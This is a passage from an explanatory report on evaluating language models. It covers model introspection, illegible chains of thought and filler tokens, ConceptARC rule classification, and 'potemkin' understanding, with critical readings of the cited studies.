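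In other experiments, researchers first train a model to follow a known strategy. As Singh and colleagues recount, Plunkett and colleagues trained models to make choices using randomly generated weights for the options' features, and the models then reported those weights accurately. Because the weights were random, the models couldn't have inferred them from common sense. They might still have stored a fact about themselves during training and repeated it later, without using the process that makes the choice.

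*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) looks for the difference between these possibilities in the network. Models trained for long enough on a decision task began to report their learned preferences accurately, with no training in self-report. As they trained on the task, the preferences moved to earlier layers, where the model's existing machinery for verbalizing them could presumably reach them. The parts of the network that mattered for the decision were also more like those that mattered for the report in models with accurate reports than in models with inaccurate ones. A researcher can measure this similarity without understanding what the report says, which would be useful for strategies people cannot read. So far the evidence comes from a restricted setting.

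In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained models to describe what activates a given feature inside Llama 3.1 8B, using the results of interpretability research as the correct answers. A second language model scored the descriptions from 0 to 100 against existing labels. Llama 3.1 8B scored 76 when describing its own features. Qwen3 8B, a different model of the same size, scored 70, and a copy of Llama without this training scored 40. The much larger Llama 3.1 70B scored 64, or 74 after the researchers first trained a translation between the two Llama models' internal activity.

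Li and colleagues conclude that a model has privileged access to its own workings, but two close relatives of the target model did just as well on this measure, at 77 each. Song and colleagues' test with near-twins, which found no special self-knowledge of grammar, would have found no privileged access here either. The advantage may come largely from sharing an internal format. The existing labels also came from another automated method, so a perfect score would mean agreement with that method, including any mistakes it made.

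None of these experiments had a model describe a complete strategy, such as the two paths Claude uses to add numbers. They show that models can report faithfully on single features, preferences or changes, and that researchers need separate evidence before relying on such a report.

### Working that people cannot read

Unlike an explanation given afterward, a chain of thought is written before the model answers, so the model can use it to reach the answer. Developers use reinforcement learning to train reasoning models to write long chains of thought. This training strengthens whatever led to a rewarded result, so if the reward depends only on the final answer, nothing requires the text to stay readable.

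In 2025 Arun Jose tested 14 models on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. Ten were reasoning models, including DeepSeek's R1, Alibaba's QwQ and six versions of Claude. Another language model, GPT-4o, graded the text for illegibility. A score of 1 meant clear prose, 3 meant some condensed phrasing, and anything above 5 was hard to follow. In one chemistry problem, R1 began in fluent English that scored 1. By the end, its text scored 8 and mixed scraps of chemistry with unrelated words, some from other languages, before R1 gave its answer.

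Every reasoning model tested except the Claude models sometimes wrote illegible passages, though they always returned to legible text for the final answer. The passages were more common later in the chain of thought and on harder questions. DeepSeek V3, the model R1 was built from, almost never produced them, so Jose suspected that reinforcement learning caused them.

To test whether the illegible text helped QwQ answer correctly, Jose cut its chains of thought at the first passage that scored 6 or more. He then gave the model the legible beginning of each and made it answer immediately. Accuracy fell by 53 per cent. This is almost certainly a relative fall, not one of 53 percentage points, because the larger R1 got only about 40 per cent of these questions right, and QwQ's original accuracy is unlikely to have been as high as 53 per cent.

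However, the cut removed legible reasoning as well as nonsense. Suppose a chain reads "36 + 59 is 95, marinade, 95 + 12 is 107". Stopping before "marinade" also removes the second addition, so the model will do worse even if the strange word did nothing. Jose got similar results with passages a tenth as long, which makes it less likely that he had discarded much legible text before the nonsense began, but he would still have discarded any legible steps after it. A better test would delete only the meaningless words and retrain the model on the cleaned text, so that the unfamiliar format would not itself cause errors.

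Jose also had QwQ answer each of the same questions 100 times and compared how illegible each attempt was with whether it succeeded. Less legible attempts did better on some questions and worse on others. The average correlation was close to zero (0.061), so illegible reasoning gave the model no general advantage.

Much of the strange text from R1 then turned out to be caused by the outside company Jose had used to run the model, which had probably set it up badly. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* repeated his experiment with a different host, and the average illegibility score fell from 4.3 to 2.3, with no example above 5. On the questions where the original text had been least legible, the share of wrong answers also fell, from 78 to 48 per cent. Jose found this convincing and conceded that his paper did not support some of its claims. He thought the results from the Qwen family, to which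 QwQ belongs, were less affected, but he wasn't confident.

An evaluator could therefore have mistaken a damaged model for one with an alien way of reasoning. The scores are also somewhat uncertain, since Jose reported that the grader had marked down some passages that were readable but hard to follow. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) measures legibility by how much weaker models' accuracy improves as they are given more of a stronger model's chain, rather than by judging the prose. On 84,396 chains from 12 models, the leading open models did relatively poorly. By this measure, a fluent chain can be less legible than a clumsy one if it leaves out steps that the reader needs.

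### Private notation, noise or extra computation

Illegible text could mean that the model has invented its own notation, perhaps for alien concepts. Jose thought this unlikely, because a notation more efficient than English should have led to better answers, and the Claude models did very well with legible text. But the near-zero correlation only counts against a notation better than English, since one that worked about as well would produce the same result.

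The text could also be noise that training failed to remove. *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* deliberately produced such noise in models of 1.5 billion parameters by making their word choices unusually random during training. Strange tokens (words or pieces of words) filled the text, but accuracy on school mathematics held steady or rose. In a problem about saving for a phone, the steps 800 − 240 = 560 and 560 ÷ 80 = 7 appeared in plain English between runs of symbols and computer code. The model seemed to have learned to ignore the rest. The researchers also rewarded larger models for brevity, hoping for a compressed code that worked, but found no good example. These were small models under unrealistic conditions, so the results show only that noise can be harmless.

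Jose preferred a third explanation, that the words help the model for some reason other than their meaning. A model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so each additional token allows more computation before it must answer. Training rewards all the text that preceded a right answer, so it may preserve words that helped only in this way.

*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) gives direct evidence that models can use meaningless text like this. The researchers asked two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, questions such as "What is the atomic number of tungsten plus the atomic number of carbon?" and put filler, such as a row of dots, between the question and the answer. The filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31 to 61 per cent on small systems of equations, and from 54 to about 72 per cent on sums with one fact to recall. On sums with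 two facts, the gain was only 3 points. Dots, counting and the alphabet helped about equally, but scrambled letters or numbers helped less.

That last detail matters for illegible chains of thought because, if models mainly needed more tokens, a row of dots would serve them better than a jumble of unrelated words. Extra computation could explain why a model can tolerate or even benefit from nonsense, but it doesn't obviously explain why training would produce nonsense rather than plain text.

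The model's internal activity at the dots reveals intermediate results that the dots themselves do not show. Brauer and colleagues translated this activity into the tokens that the model was closest to producing. They found the first atomic number (74 for tungsten) in the early dots, the second (6 for carbon) later, and their sum just before the answer. Their automatic method recovered such intermediate values in 82 to 94 per cent of cases, without being given the correct values. They also copied the activity at the dots from one question into another. In 500 pairs of one-fact sums, the first question's answer typically rose from 96th to 11th place among the model's candidates for the second, and the model gave it outright in 13 per cent of cases. The model's answer therefore depends partly on what it computes at the dots.

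The ability to benefit from filler seems fairly new. Brauer and colleagues note that earlier commercial models gained nothing from it, whereas Greenblatt found that 300 counting tokens raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on questions with three linked steps from 18 to 34 per cent. Written reasoning is also becoming less necessary for hard tasks. Inc. Russia, a business news site, reported in November 2026 that OpenAI researchers had found this trend across models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. The researchers reportedly attribute it to design choices and the cost of long chains as well as to greater ability.

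### When the words do matter

*Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, 2025) trained models from scratch on problems whose solution steps a program could check. Models that learned from steps belonging to other problems did about as well as those that learned from correct steps, and better on unfamiliar kinds of problem. Even models trained only on correct examples sometimes reached the right solution through invalid steps. These results do not show that models in general ignore the meaning of their working.

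*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) found a limit to this in school mathematics. Models trained on swapped working could still reach right answers, but as problems required more operations, their accuracy fell much more sharply than that of models trained on correct working. A network can do a short calculation internally, whatever steps it writes, but for a longer one it may need to store intermediate results in the text, and then the content of the steps matters. Researchers who tested only short problems would have missed the difference.

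Even when a chain of reasoning is perfectly readable, it is hard to tell which steps matter. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) stopped a model after each step of its reasoning, let it finish 50 times from there, and counted how often it reached its original answer. In one geometry problem, the model twice considered that it might have made an error. Its chance of reaching the original answer did not change the first time, but rose from about 52 to 94 per cent the second time, when it found a wrong sign in a point's position. Language models that judged the steps from the text alone did better than a simple baseline but fell well short of the best performance the data allowed. Training them for this task helped mostly with chains that ended in a wrong answer.

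A step can also score low on this measure and still be part of the strategy, because removing it makes little difference if the model would have written something equivalent a few lines later. For the same reason, Du and colleagues go too far in concluding that many problems are effectively solved before the response begins. They found that a small model's chance of success was above one half from the first step in 61 per cent of its responses with extended reasoning, against 24 per cent without. But each of the 50 continuations included new reasoning, so a high chance at the start shows that the model reliably solves the problem when it can write out more reasoning. It doesn't show that the model could solve the problem without writing.

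A model's account is therefore evidence of different things depending on how it was produced. Claude's description of carrying shows that it can state a correct method and apply it to an example. This is a real competence, and a teacher could test it further by having Claude write out the carries in longer sums. But the description is only weak evidence of how Claude produced 95. A written chain of thought is better evidence of strategy, but only to the extent that changing a step changes the answer in the way the step's meaning predicts. Illegible text proves neither confusion nor a superior way of thinking, and even when removing it hurts performance, that doesn't reveal what the model was computing. To find that out, researchers have to look at the model's internal activity. When DeepSeek V3 failed on the two-fact sums, for example, both atomic numbers were usually present at the dots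 but their total was missing, so the model had recalled the facts and failed to add them.

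## ConceptARC: judging abstraction by the rules a model writes

Claude's claim to have carried a 1 is hard to test from its answer, because carrying and the method researchers found inside the model both give 95. An explanation is easier to check when it is a general rule, because anyone can apply the rule to a new case and compare the result. Researchers have used a set of visual puzzles called ConceptARC to collect such rules from people and AI models. They sorted the rules mainly by whether they matched the ones the puzzles' designers had in mind, which isn't quite the same as whether the rules would work on new cases.

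ConceptARC's format comes from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, called demonstrations. The same rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Grids can have up to 30 × 30 cells in ten colours, and a single wrong cell makes the answer wrong. Chollet wanted the puzzles to require only the basic knowledge of objects, small numbers and simple geometry that people have from early in life.

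A solver can still get one puzzle right for a reason unrelated to the concept it tests. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell, 2023) therefore uses easier puzzles grouped by concept. It covers 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" and "count", with ten puzzles for each and three test grids per puzzle. That gives 480 test items, which later papers often call 480 tasks. In one puzzle about sameness, the solver must keep only the objects that have the same shape, and in another, only the lines that run in the same direction. A shortcut that solves one puzzle is unlikely to solve most of its group. People, who had three attempts at each item, got more than 80 per cent right on every concept, while GPT-4 never got above 33 per cent on any of them.

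### Sorting the rules

By 2025 models could match people's scores. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025, revised 2026), Beger, Yi and colleagues tested OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, all from the first half of 2025. The models saw each grid either as an image or as text, with each cell's colour given as a digit from 0 to 9, and had to state a rule in words along with their answer. The researchers compared them with people using unpublished data from the 2023 study, in which people had worked from images and described their rule after solving an item.

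The team called a rule correct-intended if it fitted the demonstrations and used the designers' concept, correct-unintended if it fitted the demonstrations without using that concept, and incorrect if it didn't fit them. Because "correct" refers only to the demonstrations, a model with a correct-unintended rule may get the test grid right or wrong.

Given the items as text and set to medium reasoning effort, o3 got 77.1 per cent right at the first attempt, compared with 73 per cent for people. The team labelled the rules of all three models in a slightly different setting, where the models could also run Python code, and the table gives those results as percentages. The last column is calculated from Beger and colleagues' percentages. Its figure for people is a minimum because nobody collected their rules for wrong answers.

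| Solver | Right answers | Right answers with an unintended or incorrect rule | Items with the intended rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, text | 75.6 | 27 | 57 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, text | 55.0 | 19 | 58 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, text | 60.4 | 28 | 46 |
| o3, images | 29.2 | 30 | 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, images | 6.9 | 39 | 14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, images | 5.8 | 21 | 24 |
| People, images | 73 | 7 | at least 54 |

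About 27 per cent of o3's right answers on text came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7 per cent of people's. In the setting without Python, where o3 scored 77.1 per cent, the share was 32 per cent. On text, o3 was 20 points more accurate than Claude, but the two wrote the intended rule about equally often. Some of Claude's lower accuracy came from an auxiliary factor, formatting, which mattered most in the setting without Python. Claude's score there rises from 60.2 to 72.5 per cent if right grids in the wrong format also count.

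The models did much worse with images, but they found the intended rule more often than the right answer. For o3, the figures were 40.0 and 29.2 per cent. The models often misjudged the size of a grid or put an object slightly out of place, so they could find the rule and still get the answer wrong. Judging by accuracy alone would overestimate how often o3 found the designers' concepts with text and underestimate it with images.

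These results depend on human judgement, so four annotators independently classified the same 192 rules. Any two annotators agreed on an average of 84.8 per cent of them. Corrected for chance, agreement was 0.70, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. With agreement this high, careless labelling is unlikely to explain the gap between o3 and people. But the annotators belonged to one team and may have shared a preference for rules that sound familiar, which their agreement would not reveal.

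The researchers also gave 48 of the items to each model three times. Overall accuracy and the mix of labels stayed about the same, but a model's three rules for an item all got the same label for only 54 to 56 per cent of items. A model that writes an odd rule once may therefore write a different one the next time.

### Top and bottom, or small and low-numbered

In one puzzle, the solver has to remove the top and bottom objects from grids that each contain several. One person's rule was "Simply remove the top object and the bottom object only", and Claude wrote much the same. Gemini, working from the digits, proposed sorting the shapes from smallest to largest, breaking ties by colour number, and deleting the first two. This rule fit all the demonstrations, so the team labelled it correct-unintended, although it gave a wrong answer on the test grid. o3's rule was to delete every shape of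 the smallest size, which did not fit the demonstrations.

A simplified version shows how the intended rule and Gemini's can give the same answer by accident. Its grid contains four shapes, one above another, each made of four cells.

| Position | Colour | Original number | New number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | Blue | 1 | 1 |
| Second | Yellow | 4 | 4 |
| Third | Green | 3 | 2 |
| Bottom | Red | 2 | 3 |

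The intended rule removes blue and red. Because all the shapes are the same size, Gemini's rule goes by colour number and removes colours 1 and 2, which are also blue and red. If green and red swapped numbers, the picture would look the same and the intended rule would still remove blue and red, but Gemini's rule would remove blue and green.

Gemini's rule fails regardless of which rule looks more human. The numbers are arbitrary names for colours, so a rule that gives a different answer for the same picture when the colours are renumbered depends on something irrelevant. This test assumes that the numbers are arbitrary, which is true in these puzzles but not for a program that adds, where swapping 2 and 3 would change the question.

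An evaluator could test Gemini's written rule by applying it to renumbered grids. To test the model itself, the evaluator would renumber the whole puzzle, including the demonstrations, and let Gemini try again. The old rule would no longer fit, and Gemini might well find the intended one.

Beger and colleagues did a preliminary experiment of the second kind with GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model. They replaced each digit with a symbol, so that 0 became an exclamation mark, 1 a question mark and so on. They used the public test puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, the original ARC, and from its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2. In two runs on ARC-AGI-1, the model scored 77.2 and 80.8 per cent with digits but 63.2 and 67.1 per cent with symbols. On ARC-AGI-2, its scores fell from about 23 per cent to 16.8 and 13.5 per cent.

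They conclude that the model has adapted too closely to the usual digits, probably by training on ARC puzzles, and may use numerical shortcuts. Replacing the digits with symbols does prevent a model from sorting by colour number, but it also turns the grids into an unfamiliar kind of text, which could be harder to read even for a model that uses the intended rule. The dispute over analogies in a shuffled alphabet is similar. Shuffling which digit stands for which colour would separate the two explanations better, because the text would look as familiar as before. With symbols, the model also kept more than four fifths of its score on ARC-AGI-1, so most of its success there did not depend on the digits.

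Renumbering exposes only the rules that use the numbers. In a puzzle that asks for the bottom shape in an overlapping pile, Claude picked the colour with the lowest density (the number of visible cells divided by the area of the smallest box around them). A covered shape has cells missing, so this rule works on all the demonstrations and would have worked on the puzzle's other test grids. To expose it, an evaluator would have to put a ring on top of a solid shape, since a ring has a low density even when nothing covers it. In general, the evaluator looks for a property that only one of the two rules uses, either the intended rule or the model's, and changes that property alone.

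### Rules that are only unfamiliar

Some of the rules in the correct-unintended group may be better than the label suggests. In an "inside and outside" puzzle, Gemini's rule was to turn a magenta cell black if it touched a black area that connects to the edge of the grid. Checking for a path to the edge is a good way to test whether something is outside a closed shape, although the team gives this rule as an example of a model using local connections in place of the concept of containment. The rule's weakness is instead that it would leave the middle cell of a solid 3 × 3 magenta block unchanged, because that cell touches no black cell.

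In another puzzle, the solver has to extract one copy of a repeated object. o3 wrote a long procedure that deletes the background from each row and then looks for the shortest pattern that repeats across and down. The team comments that it "bears no relation to the intended concept". But the smallest repeating unit is a reasonable definition of one copy of a repeated pattern. The procedure would go wrong on an object with a hole, because it would also delete the background inside the hole.

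Both rules have faults that a test could reveal, and being hard to recognise isn't one of them. The label correct-unintended groups them with sorting by colour number, which has no connection to the task. Beger and colleagues say they don't consider such rules incorrect, only different from humanlike abstraction. The category is sensible for their question, but it would be a mistake to treat every rule in it as a shortcut.

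The team's figures for o3 on text allow a rough comparison of the two kinds of rule. When o3 wrote an intended rule, it got the test grid right on about 264 of 275 items, or 96 per cent. When it wrote a correct-unintended rule, it was right on 76 of 137, or 55 per cent. So the label predicts success on a new grid. This is to be expected because the right answer is defined as the one the designers' rule gives. An unintended rule that gives a different answer counts as wrong even if the demonstrations support it equally well.

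A small set of examples nearly always fits more than one rule. *ARCANA* (2026), a recent puzzle collection, states that in such cases the intended rule is the one most natural to humans. Moskvichev and colleagues relied on their own intuitions about human concepts, and later found that a few of their puzzles had more than one reasonable answer.

People who accept the same demonstrations can still disagree about how far the rule extends. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026), which mainly studies whether models can use a rule in several ways, describes an ARC puzzle with 3 × 3 grids in which the position of a grey cell decides the colour of its row. Other researchers had written two programs to generate more examples. One keeps to 3 × 3 grids, while the other makes the grids wider and divides each row into three regions. Both programs are consistent with the demonstrations. When models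 had to write their rules as code, and the test cases came from the collection with the broader interpretations of the rules, accuracy across the puzzles fell to about 3 per cent. Beger, Yi and Mitchell reasonably blame the test cases, since a solver had little reason to expect them. But any claim that a rule fails to generalise depends on which new cases someone considers fair.

People don't always find the designers' rule either. In *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving*, Ahn, Do and colleagues (2026) gave 75 ARC puzzles to 260 people, who solved about 80 to 90 per cent of them within three attempts. People who failed often submitted the same wrong grid as one another, so some rules come naturally to people even though the designers didn't intend them.

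### How far a written rule reveals the strategy

To test whether models made up their rules, Beger and colleagues checked whether each rule matched the grid the model gave with it. When tasks were presented as text, the two matched in 98.1 per cent of cases for o3, 94.5 per cent for Gemini and 92.4 per cent for Claude. They take this as support for treating the rules as a stand-in for the models' reasoning.

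This check compares a rule with an output, so Claude's explanation that it carried would pass. A model could also write "remove the top and bottom objects", delete the right shapes by some other method, and count as consistent. Judging by the rules may therefore overestimate the share of right answers that rest on the intended concept.

The check is more informative when the intended rule and the model's stated rule produce different grids. In the puzzle above, Gemini's rule about size and colour number led to a wrong grid. If the model had used the intended rule and then invented an odd explanation, its grid would have been right. More than half of o3's wrong answers on text came with a correct-unintended rule. Nearly all of its grids matched its rules, so in most of these cases the odd rule describes what the model did to the grid. The model could still have worked out the grid another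 way and then found a description that fits. To settle that, researchers would need a causal intervention, which outsiders can't perform on commercial models whose internal activity they can't access.

The comparison with people is also flawed, because people saw coloured shapes while the models in the main comparison saw rows of digits. Anyone given a table of digits is more likely to notice numerical order. Beger and colleagues also counted words, and found that people more often mention objects, squares and lines, while the models more often mention cells, rows and values. The format alone could explain much of that difference. They acknowledge that nobody has tested people on the digits, but reply that earlier claims about humanlike abstraction in models rested on the same text format.

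When o3 saw the puzzles as images, as people had, 30 per cent of its right answers still came with an unintended or incorrect rule. In the puzzles about overlapping shapes, 71 per cent of the models' rules that fitted the demonstrations were unintended when the puzzles were given as text, and 63 per cent when they were given as images. The digits therefore can't be the whole explanation, although o3 could use Python to turn an image back into numbers, and often did well only when it had that option.

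A more serious difficulty is that the team could not classify the rules behind about 19 per cent of people's right answers, because the rules were missing or too unclear. If all of those answers had relied on unintended or incorrect rules, the human figure would rise from 7 to 26 per cent and almost equal o3's. That is very unlikely, since an unclear description often comes from someone who solved the puzzle and didn't bother to explain it. Leaving those answers out puts the human figure at about 9 per cent. The gap between people and o3 is probably real, but the two headline figures make its size look more certain than it is.

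### A larger test, and the models of 2026

ConceptARC has only three test grids per puzzle, and newer models may have trained on it because it has been public since 2023. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, November 2026) introduces a larger set, ConceptARC-100, with 100 new puzzles for each of the same 16 concepts. Each puzzle has three demonstrations and ten test grids. A program builds every puzzle from a layout, a way of selecting objects and an operation such as recolouring or moving them. Reviewers then checked all 1,600 puzzles and corrected the 6.2 per cent that were inconsistent or ambiguous.

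The best model tested, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, got 63 per cent of the test grids right. It solved at least one of the ten grids in 93 per cent of the puzzles, but all ten in only 23 per cent. If, for each puzzle, it had either found the rule and applied it perfectly or missed it completely, it would have solved all ten grids in about 63 per cent of the puzzles. A model that solves one grid of a puzzle has often not learned a procedure that it can apply reliably to the others.

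These failures could come from rules that work only on some grids, or from mistakes in applying a good rule, since one wrong cell makes a grid count as failed. Mondorf and colleagues did not collect written rules, so their scores can't separate the two. Another experiment of theirs suggests that too few demonstrations can be a large part of the problem, at least for small networks. They trained a network of 18 million parameters only on the demonstrations, and it solved all ten grids in 2 per cent of the puzzles. With 24 demonstrations per puzzle instead of three, it did so in 58 per cent. Three demonstrations fit many possible rules, and a solver that lacks the designers' expectations needs more evidence to exclude the wrong ones.

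The study covers only models that anyone can download and two small networks trained from scratch, so it does not show how the strongest commercial models would do. On the original ConceptARC, Qwen3.5-27B scored 86.7 per cent, well above both o3 and people's first attempts. Commercial models score close to the maximum on the related ARC tests. ARC Prize's *Results*, a list kept by the organisation that runs competitions on the puzzles, has OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 98.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 in November 2026, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 98.5 and 93.8 per cent. These scores count only right answers, so they do not show whether the newer models write fewer unintended rules than o3 did.

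Mondorf and colleagues also looked at how models represent the puzzles internally. They recorded a model's activity at the end of the third demonstration and compared puzzles in threes: a reference puzzle, one that shares a label with it and one that doesn't. If the label had no effect on how the model organises the puzzles, the one that shares it would be closer to the reference half the time. In the layer of Qwen3.5-27B where the effect was strongest, puzzles with the same operation were closer in 73.4 per cent of comparisons, and puzzles with the same concept in 64.5 per cent. Visual similarity explains little of this, because the figure for operations was still 71.6 per cent when the researchers compared only puzzles that looked alike.

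So "recolour what is inside the box" tends to be closer to "recolour what is above the line" than to "remove what is inside the box". The designers would group the two "inside the box" puzzles together. A person who saw the puzzles without labels named the designers' concept for 97 per cent of them, so the human grouping is easy to see. But a solver needs to know both which objects to change and what to do to them, and grouping puzzles by what to do is no less abstract than grouping them by which objects to change. An evaluator who expected a competent model to group puzzles by the designers' concepts would mark Qwen down for a difference that need not affect its answers.

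It is also unclear whether Qwen uses this grouping. The researchers took their measurements before the model had seen the test grid or written any reasoning, and they describe the link to behaviour as a correlation. They suggest shifting a puzzle's representation towards the cluster for another operation, say from recolouring to removal, and checking whether the model starts removing objects.

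## Models that define a concept correctly and misapply it

When models saw ConceptARC's puzzles as images, they often wrote the rule the designers had in mind and then drew the wrong grid. Beger and colleagues concluded that accuracy alone would underestimate what the models had grasped. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) similarly found that models stated concepts well but applied them poorly, but they concluded that the good statements create an illusion of understanding. They named this illusion after Potemkin villages, which were façades with nothing behind them.

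In one example, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. But when it had to fill in the third line of a poem whose other lines ended in "out", "frost" and "lost", it ended the line with "soft". When the researchers asked whether "out" rhymes with "soft", it seemed to recognise that it doesn't. The researchers say that no human would give this combination of answers. That may be too strong, because "soft" nearly rhymes with "frost" and "lost", and a person in a hurry could match the wrong lines.

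### Keystone questions

A teacher can't test a pupil on every possible haiku, so she asks a few questions and infers the rest. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that this works because people misunderstand concepts in only a few, predictable ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a single poem can expose the mistake. If models misunderstand concepts in other ways, the same questions may miss their mistakes.

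In symbols, X is the set of all texts relevant to a concept, such as poems and proposed definitions. An interpretation of the concept is a function f that gives each text a 1 if it counts as valid and a 0 if it doesn't. The correct interpretation is f*. Fₕ is the set of interpretations that people can have, and Fₗ is the set that language models can have. A keystone is a minimal set of texts S such that

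if f is in Fₕ and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*.

A person who judges every text in the keystone set S correctly must have the correct interpretation of the concept, f*. A model has potemkin understanding if it judges every text in S correctly but its interpretation, f, differs from f* on some other text. Each text on which they differ is a potemkin.

As a simplified example of how this can happen, suppose people only ever had the first three interpretations in this table. The table shows the answer to "Is this a haiku?" under each interpretation, for poems with different syllable counts.

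| Interpretation | 5-7-5 | 4-6-4 | 6-6-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables (correct) | yes | no | no |
| Lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables | no | no | no |
| Any three short lines | yes | yes | yes |
| Model A: three lines, 17 syllables in total | yes | no | yes |
| Model B: three lines, an even total | no | yes | no |

The 5-7-5 and 4-6-4 poems form a keystone because each of the two human mistakes leads to a wrong answer on one of them. Model A classifies both poems correctly but then accepts the 6-6-5 poem, and this error is a potemkin.

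No person in the example shares Model B's misunderstanding, but the same two poems expose it. An examiner who replaced the 4-6-4 poem with the 6-6-5 one would catch both models and both human mistakes. An exam can therefore be valid for models that misunderstand in ways people don't, as long as it excludes every wrong interpretation in Fₗ. Mancoridis and colleagues prove that a keystone is a valid test if Fₗ = Fₕ, but this doesn't support the claim in their abstract that such tests are valid only if models' misunderstandings mirror people's.

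The argument still matters in practice, because teachers know from long experience how pupils go wrong, but nobody has comparable knowledge of how models do. An examiner may therefore not know to include a 6-6-5 poem in the exam. A single potemkin does prove that the exam failed for that model.

Misapplying a concept proves less about understanding when understanding is defined as all or nothing. Model A misjudges only poems that divide 17 syllables in an unusual way, whereas a person who thinks a haiku's lines have 5, 8 and 5 syllables rejects every real haiku. The definition treats both the same, because each one's interpretation of the concept (f) differs from the correct one (f*). *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) criticises a similar habit of treating thought as something a system either has at a human level or lacks entirely.

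### The benchmark and its error rates

To find out how common potemkins are, Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. The models were Llama 3.3, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Qwen2-VL and DeepSeek's V3 and R1, all from 2024 or the start of 2025. The researchers used a correct definition as the keystone. They then asked the models to classify examples, generate examples under extra constraints, and edit an example so that it did or didn't fit the concept, for instance by filling a gap in a haiku.

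The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. After a correct definition, the failure rates were 0.55 for classification, 0.40 for generation and 0.40 for editing. The classification figure is on a different scale from the other two. A model that guesses between yes and no is wrong half the time, so the researchers doubled the error rate to make 1.0 stand for chance. A rate of 0.55 therefore means that about 27.5 per cent of the answers were wrong. (A version of the paper by Mancoridis and colleagues prints 0.44 as the overall classification rate, but the seven models' rates average 0.55.)

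A post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that the doubling inflates the results and makes them harder to read. It then halves all three rates, which is a mistake because the generation and editing rates were not doubled. Each model gave nine game-theory examples, for instance, so Claude's generation rate of 0.22 there is two failures out of nine. The models did fail about 40 per cent of the time on generation and editing.

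The rates vary widely by subject. The table shows the percentage of wrong responses after a correct definition, averaged over the seven models, with the doubling removed.

| Subject | Classification | Generation | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 27 | 40 | 34 |
| Game theory | 21 | 71 | 42 |
| Psychological biases | 35 | 16 | 29 |

The models were best at recognising examples from game theory and worst at producing them. Gemini failed all nine generation prompts but misclassified only 18 per cent of the examples. The generation prompts were demanding. One type required a game in which, at equilibrium, a player chooses the first action with a given probability, such as 0.3. The model has to work backwards through equations to find suitable payoffs, and a student who understands equilibrium could easily fail to do that without pen and paper. One constraint, as worded in the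 appendix, is impossible to meet. It requires a symmetric game in which all of both players' payoffs are different, but two players who choose the same action in a symmetric game must receive the same payoff. This affects at most one response per model.

The answer key for psychological biases is open to dispute. The models had to say whether a Reddit post showed a bias such as naive cynicism, and the correct answer was the majority view of three experts, even when they split two to one. DeepSeek R1 was wrong on 9 per cent of the game-theory examples and 41 per cent of the psychological-bias examples. Some of that gap may reflect disputable labels rather than a poor grasp of the biases.

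Nobody gave the tasks to people, so the LessWrong post's claim that people who know a definition would fail less often than the models is a guess. It is plausible for haikus and rhymes but hard to judge for the game-theory prompts.

### Whether a definition is a keystone

The benchmark is also based on the assumption that people who can define a concept can use it. But according to the LessWrong post, students often memorise definitions they can't apply, and research on mathematics teaching supports this claim. *One machine, three drawings* (2026) describes a 1989 study in which Vinner and Dreyfus questioned 271 college students and 36 teachers about functions. Many who gave the modern definition worked with a mental picture of functions that contradicted it. In another study, pupils of 14 and 15 who had already learned about functions found it hard to accept that a constant function, which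 gives the same output for every input, is a function.

For at least some concepts, therefore, a correct definition is not enough to show that a person understands the concept. This weakens the claim that the models' pattern of answers is inhuman, although the models still misapplied the concepts.

Models that write good definitions may also fail to notice errors in the definitions they are given. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) found 69 falsified definitions that every model it tested accepted. In 78 other cases, both reasoning models accepted a falsified definition that at least one of the other models rejected. One of these described a spare component that takes over when a failure occurs, but left out that the failure must be in the primary component. Models with broad knowledge seem to fill in the missing part without noticing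 the omission, as a human expert reading quickly might.

Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated the objection that one definition is too little. They ran a simulation in which a model also had to classify up to four examples correctly before they credited it with passing the keystone. They then measured how often it got all ten further classifications right. This score, which they call "concept understanding", rose from 0.19 with the definition alone to 0.40 with four examples. They describe the gain as modest, but it shows that adding a few examples to a definition makes a noticeably better test. The measure is also harsh, because one error in ten counts as failure. If every answer had the same independent chance of being right, a score of 0.40 would correspond to about 91 per cent accuracy on each question, and 0.19 to about 85 per cent.

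### Models that disagree with themselves

A model could misunderstand a concept consistently, like the person who believes a haiku has 5-8-5 syllables, or it could apply the concept differently each time. To tell these apart, Mancoridis and colleagues asked nine models for five examples and five non-examples of each concept. In a separate conversation, they showed each text to the model that had written it and asked whether it fitted the concept.

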